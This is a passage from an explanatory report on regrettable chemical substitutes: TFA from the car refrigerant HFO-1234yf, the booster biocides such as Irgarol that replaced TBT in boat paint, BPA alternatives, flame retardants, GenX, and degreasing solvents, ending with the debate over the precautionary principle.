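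Studies also disagree about where the TFA lands. The preprint *Increasing and Widespread Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid from Global Emissions of HFO-1234yf* estimates that 86 to 97 per cent of it falls outside the region that released the gas, and 57 per cent falls in the oceans. In September 2026 an anonymous referee objected that only about 5 per cent of the TFA from European emissions lands in Europe in the preprint's model. Earlier studies had put the figure at 31 to 42 per cent. The preprint attributes such differences partly to how each study defines its regions, but the referee replied that this could not explain such a large gap.

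The referee's objection seems strong, because a gas that lasts about two weeks should leave a good part of its TFA fairly near where it was emitted. Swiss measurements suggest that it does. In *Trifluoroacetate (TFA) in precipitation and surface waters in Switzerland*, Henne, Storck and colleagues (2025) found that TFA in Swiss rain and rivers had risen four- to sixfold since 1996 and 1997. They attributed 48 per cent of the TFA that fell on the Swiss lowlands to HFOs and 15 per cent to longer-lived gases, and could not explain the rest. The dispute affects estimates of how much TFA Europe receives from its own emissions, but not the global total.

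Henne and colleagues estimate that pesticides put two to three times as much TFA into Swiss cropland as the air does, so replacing the refrigerant HFO-1234yf would solve only part of the problem.

Projections of TFA from HFO-1234yf are alarming but uncertain. The UN's 2022 ozone assessment projected that the gas would produce 340,000 to 490,000 tonnes of TFA a year by 2050. Companies currently make an estimated 50,000 to 59,000 tonnes of HFO-1234yf a year, so reaching that range would require production to grow at least sixfold and nearly all of the gas to escape.

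### Whether TFA is dangerous

The UN's Environmental Effects Assessment Panel, which advises governments under the Montreal Protocol, judges the risk from TFA to be "de minimis", or too small to matter, at current concentrations. *Environmental Deposition of Trifluoroacetic Acid Due To Long‐Lived CFC Replacements and Anaesthetics* (2026), a fluorocarbon industry website's response to the first Hart paper, cites this finding. It also argues that the Atlantic holds at least 40 million tonnes of TFA, far more than human activity could have produced, and that much of it must be natural.

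The 335,500 tonnes that Hart and colleagues calculated would be less than 1 per cent of that amount. Whether TFA has a natural source is unsettled. A 2021 review found too little evidence for one, and Henne and colleagues point to doubts about the older ocean measurements. But their archived samples of Swiss rain from before any known source gas was in use contained TFA. Even a large natural store in the ocean would not explain why the amount in Swiss rivers has risen so much since the 1990s.

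European regulators have meanwhile become more concerned. In June 2026 the risk assessment committee of the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) unanimously recommended classifying TFA as toxic to reproduction in category 1B, which usually means the evidence comes from animals. The committee also recommended classifying TFA as "persistent, mobile and toxic" and as "very persistent and very mobile", according to *RAC-77* (2026), a notice from ISPRA, Italy's environmental research institute.

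The recommendation concerns hazard, not the risk at present exposure. *Trifluoroacetic acid (TFA) in food* (2026), from Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR), explains that the proposed label means TFA may damage the unborn child and is suspected of damaging fertility. But these effects appeared only in animals, at doses far above anything found in the environment. BfR expects no health effects at the concentrations known so far in food and drinking water. The UN panel and the ECHA committee can both be right, because the panel assessed current exposure and the committee assessed what TFA can do at a high enough dose.

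The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) came closer to measuring risk by setting a limit on daily intake. Cavelier, Coja and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific Report on consumer health-based guidance values for trifluoroacetic acid*, started from a study in which TFA lowered rats' levels of thyroxine, a thyroid hormone. They took 8.6 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day as a cautious estimate of the dose that lowers thyroxine by 20 per cent. The published limits follow if that figure refers to TFA's sodium salt, which is 84 per cent TFA by weight:

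- 8.6 × 0.84 = 7.2 milligrams of TFA.
- 7.2 ÷ 100 = 0.072, to allow for differences between rats and people and among people. Rounded to 0.07, this is the limit for a single day.
- 0.072 ÷ 5 = 0.014, because nobody has done a long-term cancer study or tested properly for effects on the developing immune system. This is the limit for daily intake over a lifetime.

The previous lifetime limit was 0.05. PAN Europe, which campaigns against pesticides, argues in *EFSA’s new health-based values for TFA urge the ban of PFAS pesticides* that the new limit is still too lax.

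For a 60-kilogram adult, the new limit is 0.84 milligrams a day. Two litres of water with as much TFA as the most contaminated Swiss rain (an average of 0.96 micrograms per litre at one site) would supply about 0.002 milligrams, less than a four-hundredth of the limit. Food may well add more, but BfR does not yet have enough data to say how much.

The margin looks narrower by other standards. A Dutch institute derived an indicative value of 2.2 micrograms per litre for drinking water, which the most affected Swiss river would reach if its TFA concentration rose another two and a half times. Proposed thresholds for wildlife differ widely. One early study found no effect on the most sensitive alga at 120 micrograms per litre. The lowest published "no effect" prediction is 0.12 micrograms per litre, and average concentrations at every Swiss river and rain site in the study exceed it. Such predictions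 usually include large safety margins, so exceeding one justifies further study but does not prove harm.

The strongest reason for concern is that TFA contamination is so hard to reverse. People excrete half of the TFA they take in within two or three days, so it does not build up in the body as some other PFAS do. But it persists in the environment, moves easily through water, and often passes through the activated carbon filters that waterworks use. If a future study shows harm at lower doses, stopping emissions will not remove the TFA already in groundwater.

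### The timing of the tests

When the EU adopted its limit in 2006, chemists already knew that HFC-134a formed some TFA and that TFA was persistent. The IPCC's reassuring 2005 assessment of TFA covered gases with much lower TFA yields. In 2008 a laboratory study found that HFO-1234yf turns entirely into TFA, and by 2012 two modelling studies had examined how much TFA might fall on North America and Europe. All of this was public at least five years before the limit took full effect.

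Most of Europe's new cars were already using HFO-1234yf before regulators had the toxicity results that led to the proposed classification of TFA. PAN Europe's *Manufacturing Doubt* (2025) reports that regulators long assumed TFA had low toxicity, until ECHA asked its producers for two long-term studies in 2017. In January 2021, the companies notified European authorities of harmful effects in unborn rabbits. PAN Europe is an advocacy group, but EFSA confirms the date of that notification, which is consistent with the group's account.

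By 2008 it was known that every kilogram of the new gas would produce about a kilogram of trifluoroacetic acid, which lasts for centuries. Nobody could have known then what the toxicity studies would find, but the amount and persistence of the acid were good reasons to complete them before millions of cars contained the gas.

### Refrigerants that form no TFA

The German Environment Agency's press release *German agencies classify TFA as toxic substance* names hydrocarbons, carbon dioxide, ammonia and air as alternatives already on the market. None contains fluorine, so none can form TFA, but each has practical drawbacks. The pressures below are vapour pressures at 25 °C, and the pressure in a running system is often higher.

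| Refrigerant | Flammability | Toxicity | Pressure (bar) | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFO-1234yf | Slight, but burning releases toxic hydrogen fluoride | Low | 7 | Close to HFC-134a |
| Carbon dioxide | None | Low, though a big leak into a closed cabin is dangerous | 64 | Good in cool weather, worse in hot |
| Propane | High | Low | 10 | High |
| Isobutane | High | Low | 4 | High |
| Ammonia | Slight | High | 10 | High |

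Ammonia works well in cold stores and large factories, where trained staff can manage leaks, but it is too toxic for a car. Isobutane is already standard in European household fridges, and propane suits many small heat pumps and shop freezers. Either would be riskier in a car, which holds about ten times as much refrigerant as a fridge and may crash. Some trains use air, which is harmless, but air systems generally need more energy.

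That leaves carbon dioxide as the most realistic alternative for cars. Above 31 °C it cannot condense into a liquid at any pressure, so the air conditioning loses efficiency on hot days, when drivers need it most. In 2012 the German carmaker Daimler reported that HFO-1234yf had caught fire in its crash simulations, and it later sold some Mercedes models with carbon dioxide systems. A workable alternative therefore existed around the time the European rule took full effect, though it was expensive and few companies had experience with it.

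By the preprint's averages, a car holds 539 grams of refrigerant and leaks 4 per cent of it, about 22 grams, each year. If the gas is HFC-134a, the leak causes about as much warming as 30 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which a fairly efficient petrol car emits in about 250 kilometres, and eventually forms about 2 grams of TFA. If it is HFO-1234yf, the warming is negligible but the leak forms about 22 grams of TFA. A carbon dioxide system avoids almost all of the TFA and the warming from leaks, but it would lose its climate advantage over HFC-134a if running it took an extra 13 litres of petrol a year.

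HFO-1234yf is clearly better for the climate than HFC-134a, but it breaks down into more TFA. Nobody has yet shown that TFA does serious harm at the levels now in the environment, so it is too early to call HFO-1234yf a regrettable substitute. The case for avoiding it is strongest where isobutane, propane or ammonia is already used safely. In cars, especially in hot countries, the choice is less clear.

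Industry groups would rather contain the gas than replace it. Climate Control News' *Report examines PFAS emissions* (2026) describes a study, commissioned by a European refrigeration trade body, that found reducing leaks and recovering more refrigerant would be the most cost-effective option. That would help, since 98 per cent of the emissions in the preprint's inventory occur while cars are in use. But containment would be hard to enforce across a whole fleet, and the preprint assumes that developing countries recover none of the gas from scrapped cars.

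TFA's new classification is not yet law. Chemistry World's *Breakdown product of pesticides and refrigerants may be classed as reproductive toxicant* quotes an estimate that the European Commission will need nine to fifteen months from June 2026 to act on it. ECHA's final opinion on a proposed restriction of PFAS as a group, which would cover HFO-1234yf, is due by the end of 2026. Carmakers are asking for more time to switch. In the United States, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act of 2020, the main federal law on these gases, phases down HFCs and so encourages the move to HFOs. The University of Bristol's *Replacement ‘climate-friendly’ car refrigerant linked to rising forever chemical pollution in Europe* notes that no international agreement monitors or limits HFO production or emissions.

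## Substitutes in ship paint, plastics and solvents, 1989 to 2026

In 1989 the European Community banned the tin compound tributyltin (TBT) from paint for boats under 25 metres long. TBT kept barnacles and weed off hulls, but it also poisoned shellfish. Paint makers switched to copper paints strengthened with other poisons, several of them weedkillers. Within four years one of these weedkillers had turned up in harbours at concentrations that harm algae.

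The weedkillers were chemically unrelated to TBT, but in plastics, non-stick coatings and degreasing solvents, manufacturers more often replaced a restricted chemical with a closely related one.

### TBT and the oysters of Arcachon Bay

Anything that grows on a hull slows the ship down. *Booster biocide antifoulants*, Price and Readman's chapter in the second Late Lessons report, cites an estimate that a one-millimetre layer of slime cuts a ship's speed by 15 per cent. In the mid-twentieth century, antifouling paints contained copper, arsenic or mercury. Tributyltin (TBT), which came into use around 1960, worked very well. It let ships go longer between repaints and, unlike copper, did not corrode aluminium hulls.

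The first sign that tributyltin (TBT) paints were harmful came in 1970, when scientists found female sea snails with male sexual organs, a condition called imposex, in Arcachon Bay on the French Atlantic coast. People tolerated this because it had no obvious economic cost. Then the bay's oysters began to grow deformed shells, and the lost production was worth about 147 million dollars. France banned TBT paints in 1982, according to Lagerström, Le Bihanic and colleagues (2026), in *Sustainability ranking of antifouling coatings for leisure boats*.

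Scientists traced imposex to TBT only in the 1980s, and they have now recorded it in about 150 species. Less than 10 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per litre, the equivalent of about 25 milligrams in an Olympic swimming pool, is enough to affect molluscs. Regulators had wrongly assumed that 20 nanograms per litre would be safe.

TBT in Arcachon Bay fell from 900 ng/l in 1983 to below 10 by the late 1980s, and farmers began selling oysters again in the same period. The French ban probably explains this, since the European ban of 1989 came too late. Snails recovered more slowly in some places. At one marina in Wellington, New Zealand, a ban on TBT for small boats did not reduce imposex, because ships at a nearby commercial wharf were still leaching it. TBT also persists in sediment, with a half-life of two and a half to three years.

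Large ships kept using TBT for much longer. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, recognised the harm in 1989. Its treaty against TBT paints took effect on 17 September 2008, according to IMO's *Anti-fouling systems*.

### The switch to booster biocides

Copper was the main poison in most of the paints that replaced TBT on small boats. Some algae tolerate copper, so paint makers added a smaller amount of a second poison, known as a booster biocide. Thomas (2000), in *The environmental fate and behaviour of antifouling paint booster biocides*, counted around eighteen in use worldwide. The boosters included diuron, which was already a farm weedkiller; zinc pyrithione, the active ingredient in some anti-dandruff shampoos; and Irgarol 1051 (cybutryne), one of the triazine family of weedkillers.

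Nobody had checked what these boosters did in harbours, though people believed they were less harmful than TBT. In 1993 Readman and colleagues reported up to 1,700 ng/l of Irgarol in water on the French Riviera. They found it by chance while surveying triazine weedkillers from farms, because the same laboratory method also detects Irgarol. A booster from another chemical family would probably have gone unnoticed for longer. Later surveys found Irgarol in boating areas in Europe, Bermuda, the United States, Japan, Singapore and Australia.

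The boosters differ greatly in how long they last. The half-lives below come from the studies that Price and Readman collected. The last column shows which boosters the United Kingdom still allowed on small boats after its 2001 restrictions.

| Booster | Half-life | Allowed in the UK after 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Irgarol 1051 | 100 days | No |
| Diuron | 14 days, but no breakdown in 42 days when attached to flakes of paint | No |
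| Zineb | 4 days | Yes |
| Chlorothalonil | 1.8 days | No |
| Sea-Nine 211 | Under 1 day | No |
| Zinc pyrithione | Under 1 day | Yes |
| Dichlofluanid | 18 hours | Yes |

A booster with a long half-life can build up in the water even when boats release little of it each day. If boats in a marina release the same amount every day and no water flows in or out, the amount in the water levels off when daily breakdown equals daily release. That level is the daily release × half-life in days ÷ 0.69, which is about 145 days' worth of releases for Irgarol and about one day's worth for dichlofluanid. Tides flush real marinas, so the difference there is smaller.

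### Effects on algae and corals

Irgarol stops photosynthesis. Plants and algae use a cluster of proteins called photosystem II to capture light and pass electrons down a chain. Irgarol occupies the slot on one of these proteins, D1, where the next carrier in the chain would normally attach. Species that photosynthesise this way share 85 to 90 per cent of D1's sequence, so a chemical that blocks D1 in the slime on a hull is likely to block it in seagrass as well.

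Three sets of experiments found effects at similar concentrations. Dahl and Blanck reported in 1996 that 63 to 250 ng/l caused long-term changes in the films of algae and microbes that coat underwater surfaces. In natural plankton, three days at 70 ng/l produced half the maximum effect on a pigment that marks one group of algae. As little as 60 ng/l reduced photosynthesis in the algae that live inside reef corals and feed them. The highest concentration measured on the Riviera was nearly 30 times the 60 ng/l level.

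The evidence on corals is weaker than the evidence on algae. Irgarol can bleach corals by making them expel their algae, but corals can recover from brief exposure to low levels. When Price and Readman wrote their chapter, nobody had tested whether Irgarol worsened the bleaching caused by warm water. Irgarol was also scarce far from harbours. Around the remote Chagos islands in the Indian Ocean, researchers found it in only 2 of 31 samples, at 2 and 8 ng/l.

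Bermuda, which has reefs close to its harbours, acted on this evidence fairly quickly. Readman found high levels of Irgarol there in 1995. The government then paid for tests on local corals, and in July 2005 it banned paints containing Irgarol or diuron. In the United Kingdom, Irgarol concentrations fell by 10 to 55 per cent after the 2001 restrictions.

Paint makers added weedkillers to harm algae, but nobody had established how much would accumulate in the water. A laboratory could have measured Irgarol's half-life before 1989, and the result would have given paint makers a good reason to choose a booster that broke down in a day.

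### Comparing Irgarol with TBT

Price and Readman warn that booster biocides could do wider damage than TBT, which is best known for harming molluscs, because boosters affect the base of the food chain. Irgarol, one of these boosters, affects almost anything that photosynthesises. But it has not caused anything as obvious as the failure of the Arcachon oysters under TBT. Those oysters recovered and stayed in production as boosters came into use.

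Newer evidence makes Irgarol look worse than it did in 2013. In *Effects of the biocide cybutryne (irgarol) on freshwater invertebrates*, Oehlmann, Schabio and colleagues (2026) cite a test by Mai and colleagues in which 10 ng/l increased the number of deformed larvae in the Pacific oyster, the species that TBT had damaged at Arcachon. They also cite research on lakes in northern Germany that identified Irgarol and diuron in the sediment as major obstacles to the recovery of water plants. The lake research is some of the best evidence of damage outside the laboratory, though the effects of the two chemicals are hard to separate from those of everything else that affects a lake.

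Oehlmann and colleagues tested Irgarol on a midge, a worm and a freshwater snail. Long-term exposure to as much as 5,000 ng/l did not affect the midge, but the worm produced significantly fewer offspring at 800 ng/l. The snails carried more embryos than normal even at 50 ng/l, the lowest concentration tested, and up to three times as many at 320 ng/l. Oestrogen-like chemicals have a similar effect on this snail, but the study did not test whether Irgarol acts on hormones, and the snails could also have been holding their embryos for longer.

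In 2023 Luo and colleagues compared six antifouling biocides in coastal waters and found that Irgarol posed the highest risk, well ahead of TBT. That ranking depends on how much of each chemical is in the water today. TBT has been banned for longer, so the ranking does not show that Irgarol is more toxic.

British regulators earlier worked with a proposed standard of 24 ng/l for Irgarol. The European Union's limit in fresh water is an annual average of 2.5 ng/l, and a 2018 review proposed 0.22 ng/l. The level of TBT thought to be safe had also turned out to be too high.

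Irgarol was a regrettable substitute, but returning to TBT would not have been better. TBT did more proven damage, and paint makers could have used less persistent booster biocides instead.

### The ban on Irgarol

The European Union banned Irgarol in antifouling paint in 2017, and the United States followed in 2021. An international ban took longer, partly because governments disagreed about paint already on ships. *Proposed ban on anti-fouling systems pushed back*, in Lloyd's List, describes how Japan's opposition stalled a European proposal to make owners remove that paint by 2026.

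IMO's *Resolution MEPC.331(76)* (2021) bans applying Irgarol paint to ships after 1 January 2023. Owners must remove or seal Irgarol already in the outer coating at the next scheduled repaint, and no more than 60 months after it was last applied. A ship painted just before the ban therefore has until the end of 2027 at the latest. Ships that do not sail internationally and some smaller ships are exempt from the requirement to remove or seal existing Irgarol.

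The international ban on Irgarol took effect 30 years after the discovery on the Riviera. Irgarol is only the second entry on the treaty's list, after TBT and similar tin compounds.

### Today's boat paints

Most antifouling paints still rely on copper. Lagerström and colleagues tested seven leisure-boat paints sold in Europe: five with copper, one with the newer biocide tralopyril, and a silicone coating with no biocide. They hung painted panels in the sea for six months at Arcachon, at Hundested in Denmark and at Tjärnö on the Swedish west coast. They measured how fast the paints released biocides and modelled the resulting concentrations in marinas.

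The risk ratio in the table is each ingredient's predicted concentration divided by the level that should cause no harm, added up for the whole paint. A ratio above 1 is unacceptable under EU guidelines. The last column covers tests that exposed bacteria, algae, brine shrimp and fish larvae to water in which the panels had soaked.

| Paint | Risk ratio, Atlantic marinas | Risk ratio, Danish and Swedish marinas | Toxic in how many of four tests |
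|---|---|---|---|
| Copper (five paints) | Below 1 for four of the five | Above 1 for all five | One to four |
| Tralopyril with zinc pyrithione | 654 | 2,850 to 3,958 | Four |
| Silicone | Not calculated, as it has no biocide | Not calculated | One when new, none after six months |

The paint containing tralopyril was marketed as "environmentally safe". It was on sale before the current risk assessment applied, and it can stay on sale while regulators decide whether to approve it. Its risk ratios include a hundredfold safety margin for uncertain data, but they exceeded 1 even without that margin.

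It is less clear which ingredient causes most of the risk. The model attributed about 85 per cent of it to tralopyril. But in the water from the soaked panels, nearly all the tralopyril had turned into a less harmful product, and zinc pyrithione accounted for most of the calculated risk. Zinc pyrithione breaks down within a day and was one of the three boosters the United Kingdom kept in 2001. In the model it produced risk ratios of 100 to 681 alone, so a short half-life doesn't make a booster safe. *The Effects of Co-Exposure to Antifoulants and Microplastics* notes that its use has expanded dramatically and that there is little information on how much is in the water.

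The silicone coating ranked best overall in the new trial. Barnacles and weed grip it poorly and come off as the boat moves. In 2013 Price and Readman thought such coatings were too expensive, fragile and dependent on the boat's speed to become widespread. The coating in the trial performed well even on panels that never moved, but after six months it was still releasing silicon compounds, probably silicone oils, and there is little research on their effects.

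Another option is to use less copper. Lagerström and colleagues estimate that paint needs to release about 7 micrograms of copper per square centimetre a day to keep off barnacles and similar animals in the North Sea and Atlantic. The strongest copper paint released almost 27 micrograms per square centimetre a day in its first two months at Arcachon.

Washington State passed a law in 2011 to ban copper boat paint from 2018, before it knew whether the replacements were safer. The Washington State Department of Ecology reports that reviews in 2017 and 2019 found that some copper-free paints might do more harm, and the legislature postponed the ban. According to the department's *Antifouling Boat Paint Law* page, the ban will not take effect in 2026 either, and the next review is due by June 2029.

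Mahmoodi and Shi's 2023 review for the same department, *Toxicological Effects of Antifouling Agents on Non-target Marine Species*, found that most tests of copper's replacements were short and very few compared one biocide with another. The delay seems sensible given the results for tralopyril, though copper continues to build up in marinas.

### Bisphenol A, S and F

Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) to make hard clear plastic and the linings of food cans. Studies have linked it to poorer semen quality and effects on the immune system. Customers began to avoid it, and governments restricted some uses, such as baby bottles in the European Union in 2011. Many companies switched to bisphenol S (BPS) or bisphenol F (BPF) and labelled their products "BPA-free".

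All three molecules have two phenol rings, which are carbon rings with an oxygen-hydrogen group attached, but they differ in the short bridge between the rings. The oxygen-hydrogen groups let manufacturers link the molecules into plastic. They also make the molecules resemble oestrogen, which has a phenol ring too. Changing only the bridge therefore keeps the part of the molecule most likely to cause harm.

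The Food Packaging Forum describes a study that found higher levels of five BPA substitutes in the urine of Belgian adults in 2018 than in 2015, but no significant change in BPA. These adults seem to have taken in more of the substitutes without taking in less BPA.

Another study, from 2022, found that people with more BPS in their urine were more likely to have heart disease. This correlation is too weak a basis for its researchers' conclusion that BPS and BPF "are not safe alternatives for BPA". The body clears bisphenols quickly, so a urine sample mostly reflects the past day's exposure, whereas heart disease takes decades to develop. People who eat a lot of packaged food may also have both more BPS in their urine and more heart disease. Sweetman cites an experiment in which BPS affected the blood of rats and raised their cardiovascular risk, which makes a causal link more plausible. There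 is a good case that BPS is hazardous, but much less evidence of how much harm it does at ordinary exposures.

### Flame retardants

Under the Stockholm Convention, governments restricted two commercial mixtures of the brominated PBDEs in 2009 and a third, decaBDE, in 2017. World production of decaBDE had peaked at around 66,000 tonnes in 2002. Some manufacturers replaced PBDEs with closely related chemicals, and others with phosphorus-based organophosphate esters.

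Organophosphate flame retardants are a different chemical family from brominated ones, but manufacturers often mix both into foam or plastic without bonding them to it, so the chemicals can escape into air and dust. Three of the organophosphates, TCEP, TCPP and TDCP, contain chlorine, which is in the same group of elements as bromine. Sweetman reports that the European Chemicals Agency was considering restrictions on all three because they were widespread in the environment and might harm health.

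The evidence that people are exposed to organophosphate esters is stronger than the evidence that these chemicals harm them. The main question, which Blum and colleagues (2019) ask in the title of their review, is whether the esters are a regrettable substitution for PBDEs. They may well be, but this evidence doesn't show whether they are worse than PBDEs.

### PFOA and GenX

PFOA is a PFAS that chemical companies used in making non-stick polymers. Companies began switching to substitutes well before governments added PFOA to the Stockholm Convention in 2019. In 2006 the US EPA persuaded eight large companies to work towards eliminating it by 2015. One of the replacements was GenX, a similar molecule with a shorter fluorinated chain interrupted by oxygen.

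GenX is persistent and mobile, so it is little or no improvement on PFOA in those respects, but it leaves the body much faster than PFOA, which stays in people for years. Sweetman suggests that the substitutes may be intrinsically as toxic as the chemicals they replaced. Even so, the same daily dose of a quickly excreted substitute may be less dangerous, because less of it builds up in the body.

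In 2021 the EPA set a safe daily intake for GenX of 3 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, based on liver damage in mice. Its 2024 figure for PFOA is 0.03 nanograms, which would make PFOA a hundred times more toxic by this measure. But the PFOA figure relies on studies of people, and GenX could look safer partly because scientists have studied it less. The evidence that GenX is hazardous is fairly strong, but there is little direct evidence that it harms people.

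### Degreasing solvents

Factories clean metal parts by hanging them in hot solvent vapour, which condenses on the metal and washes off the grease. For decades the usual solvent was trichloroethylene, which causes kidney cancer. From 1994, US air-pollution rules set limits on degreasing machines that used it. Because the rules did not cover n-propyl bromide, a solvent that contains bromine instead of chlorine, many users switched to it. The EPA did not add n-propyl bromide to its list of hazardous air pollutants until 2022.

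By then there was strong evidence that n-propyl bromide was harmful. Doctors had treated workers whose nerves it had damaged, much as n-hexane damaged the mechanics' nerves in California. In 2014 the US National Toxicology Program listed it as reasonably anticipated to cause cancer in humans, mainly because of tumours in rats and mice. Of the four replacements, the evidence of harm to people is clearest for n-propyl bromide, though it comes mostly from workers with heavy exposure.

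Some users are now moving to blends of trans-1,2-dichloroethylene, which contains chlorine, and fluorinated ethers. Thomas and Marshall (2026) advise against this in *No Need for Regret*. They work at the Toxics Use Reduction Institute in Massachusetts, which helps companies find safer chemicals. Their rule of thumb is that replacing one cleaning solvent containing fluorine, chlorine or bromine with another is likely to be regrettable. They base the rule on experience rather than a count of how often such switches fail. The rule would also not have prevented the switch to n-hexane, which contains none of these elements.

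### Why companies choose close relatives

Thomas and Marshall describe a Massachusetts electronics company that replaced perchloroethylene with n-propyl bromide and later switched again, to a water-based cleaner. The company could have adopted the water-based cleaner at the outset, but it chose n-propyl bromide so that it could keep its degreasing equipment. Carmakers chose HFO-1234yf for a similar reason.

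A chemically related substitute is also more likely to work. A company that knows why BPA makes a good can lining can expect BPS to behave similarly. An unrelated material might need new machinery and years of testing, and might still fail. Even so, Sweetman notes that drop-in replacements are rarely available and that companies often have to test several candidates.

A chemically similar substitute is most dangerous when the property that makes the original useful also makes it harmful. The strong carbon-fluorine bonds that let PFOA survive in a factory also help it survive in groundwater, and its replacement, GenX, has the same bonds. In detergents, the harmful feature was the molecule's branching, which was not needed for washing, so manufacturers could remove it. Before choosing a similar chemical, a company could therefore ask which feature of the original caused the harm and whether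 the replacement shares it.

Missing data makes close chemical relatives of a banned substance more attractive than they should be. A company that checks candidates against a list of known hazards will reject the chemical that scientists have studied for 40 years and accept one that nobody has tested. The Food Packaging Forum cites a 2022 OECD report on food packaging that found the hazards of most alternatives to long-chain PFAS were poorly understood or not public. It also cites an estimate that the European Union takes about 20 years to ban a hazardous chemical, so a company can sell a hazardous replacement for a long time before regulators ban it.

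Replacing a chemical with a close relative has the advantage that toxicologists know what to test for. If BPA acts like oestrogen, they know to test BPS for the same effect. But even an unrelated chemical can be a conservative choice if it only does the same job in the same way. The paint makers who replaced TBT chose a substitute from a different chemical family, and it was still harmful. Price and Readman think this was because established paint companies tend to stick to what they know, which is "typically more biocide", while firms that could offer something different are often unaware of the market.

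## The argument over precaution and the risks of substitutes, 1995 to 2013

The use of weedkillers in boat paint after TBT was banned can be blamed on the ban or on paint makers for considering only other poisons. Writers on regulation have drawn both kinds of conclusion from such cases. In *Risk versus Risk* (1995), John Graham and Jonathan Wiener argued that efforts to reduce one risk can create others. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein later made a similar argument against the precautionary principle, the view that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to delay action against serious or irreversible harm. The Late Lessons reports defend the principle but call on regulators to be as careful about the replacement as about the original.

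### Risk trade-offs

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the 2013 Late Lessons report, Hansen and Tickner use Graham and Wiener's terms "target risk" and "countervailing risk". The target risk is the one a regulator is trying to reduce, and a countervailing risk is one that the effort unintentionally creates. When refiners replaced lead with MTBE, the target risk was damage to children's brains and the countervailing risk was undrinkable water.

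A countervailing risk shows that the regulator was wrong only if it is larger than the reduction in the target risk. When MTBE replaced lead in gasoline, the countervailing risk was clearly not larger.

Some trade-offs also disappear when people consider a third option. In the 1950s, European cities reduced lung disease from sulphur smoke partly by building taller chimneys. The European Environment Agency's first report describes how the chimneys helped nearby residents but acid gases travelled further, and Sweden seemed to suffer the most. Choosing between short and tall chimneys means choosing between protecting people's lungs in Britain and protecting nature in Sweden, whereas emitting less sulphur helps both.

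### Sunstein's objection

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) accepts weak versions of the principle, such as the one in the Rio Declaration of 1992. Under that version, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. People buy smoke alarms without expecting a fire, and Sunstein thinks governments should likewise take sensible precautions against uncertain harms.

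Sunstein criticizes the strong versions of the precautionary principle. A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued one of these, the Wingspread statement, in 1998. It covers any threat of harm, not only serious ones, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. For the sake of argument, Sunstein defines the strong principle as a rule to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He concludes that this rule ends up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all", because every option carries some possible risk.

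The replacement of lead in petrol illustrates the problem. The strong precautionary principle rules out lead because it damages children's brains, and MTBE because it belongs to a family of chemicals that break down slowly in water. It also rules out the other options, since benzene causes cancer, ethanol makes petrol evaporate more, and lower-octane petrol wastes fuel. A regulator who applied the principle consistently would have to ban them all, and suddenly having no petrol would also be dangerous.

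Sunstein also quotes another law professor, Richard Stewart, who listed four versions of the principle. The last column applies each version to MTBE.

| Version | Rule | Applied to MTBE |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Uncertainty does not prevent regulation of a possible substantial harm | The EPA may limit MTBE before anyone proves that it spoils groundwater |
| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which studies have found or predicted harm | Keep MTBE in water well below the level people can taste |
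| Best available technology | Require the best technology, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Require double-walled petrol tanks |
| Prohibitory | Ban the activity, unless supporters show there is no appreciable risk | Ban MTBE, and by the same rule lead, benzene and ethanol |

Only the prohibitory version leads to complete paralysis. Any of the other three could have reduced the contamination without keeping lead in petrol, but they also involve trade-offs. Sunstein warns that adding one margin of safety to another can lead people to switch to more dangerous products.

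Sunstein offers a psychological explanation for why so many people find the strong principle useful if it gives no guidance. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they worry about what a new product might do and overlook the harm that continues without it. They also tend to look at one problem at a time and miss the wider effects of regulating it, which he calls system neglect.

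This fits some of the history. European law from 1979 demanded safety data on new chemicals but exempted those already on sale, so replacements had to meet a requirement that old hazards did not. The US Congress debated exhaust fumes in 1990 without discussing MTBE in groundwater. But the MTBE case may have a simpler explanation. Late Lessons points out that the people who introduced MTBE relied on knowledge of engines, combustion and air pollution, and largely disregarded what was known about water. Specialists can miss a trade-off outside their field without any bias in how they think about risk.

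In a footnote, Sunstein cites the first Late Lessons report as a collection of cases in which governments responded too slowly, and he includes MTBE among them. That description fits the years after MTBE began turning up in leaks. But MTBE was also a remedy for an earlier hazard, so it would have been a good example for his own argument about trade-offs.

Sunstein expanded the argument into a book, *Laws of Fear* (2005). According to a hostile review in the magazine *America*, the book proposes an "anti-catastrophe principle" that would limit regulatory precaution to potentially catastrophic pollution. Damage to the ozone layer would presumably qualify, but MTBE in groundwater probably would not.

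### Comparing several ways to meet a need

The seventh of the twelve late lessons is that regulators should evaluate a range of options alongside the proposed one, and promote technologies that are "robust, diverse and adaptable". It appeared two years before Sunstein's article but answers much of his objection.

Their reasoning starts from how regulators normally assess chemicals. An assessor identifies a chemical's uses only to estimate how much of it people will be exposed to. Nobody then asks what else could do the job. When refiners adopted MTBE, ethanol, better engines and other ways of raising octane received little formal scrutiny.

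The comparison also has to come early, because once companies have invested in a technology, markets and institutions tend to reinforce its position, even if it is much worse than the alternatives. The technology may have got ahead by chance or by being first. The editors recommend an American method called technological options analysis, which covers alternatives already for sale and those still in development.

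This means a regulator asks which option is likely to do the least harm, so she can always choose one. If she instead asked of each option separately whether it might do harm, the answer would always be yes, and she would be paralysed. She has to weigh one harm against another, but Sunstein wants that too. He calls for "wide viewscreens", meaning that regulators should look at all the risks at stake. The two sides disagree less about how to choose a substitute than their rhetoric suggests.

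They differ more over harms that nobody has thought of. *Late Lessons* calls this ignorance and distinguishes it from risk, where people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and from uncertainty, where they know the outcomes but not the probabilities. Until 1974, people were ignorant in this sense of the damage CFCs could do to ozone.

The editors suggest two ways to prepare for surprises. One is to screen out chemicals that persist or build up in living things, which would make future surprises smaller and less serious. This screen would have flagged CFCs, MTBE and TFA, but not n-hexane, which the body gets rid of quickly.

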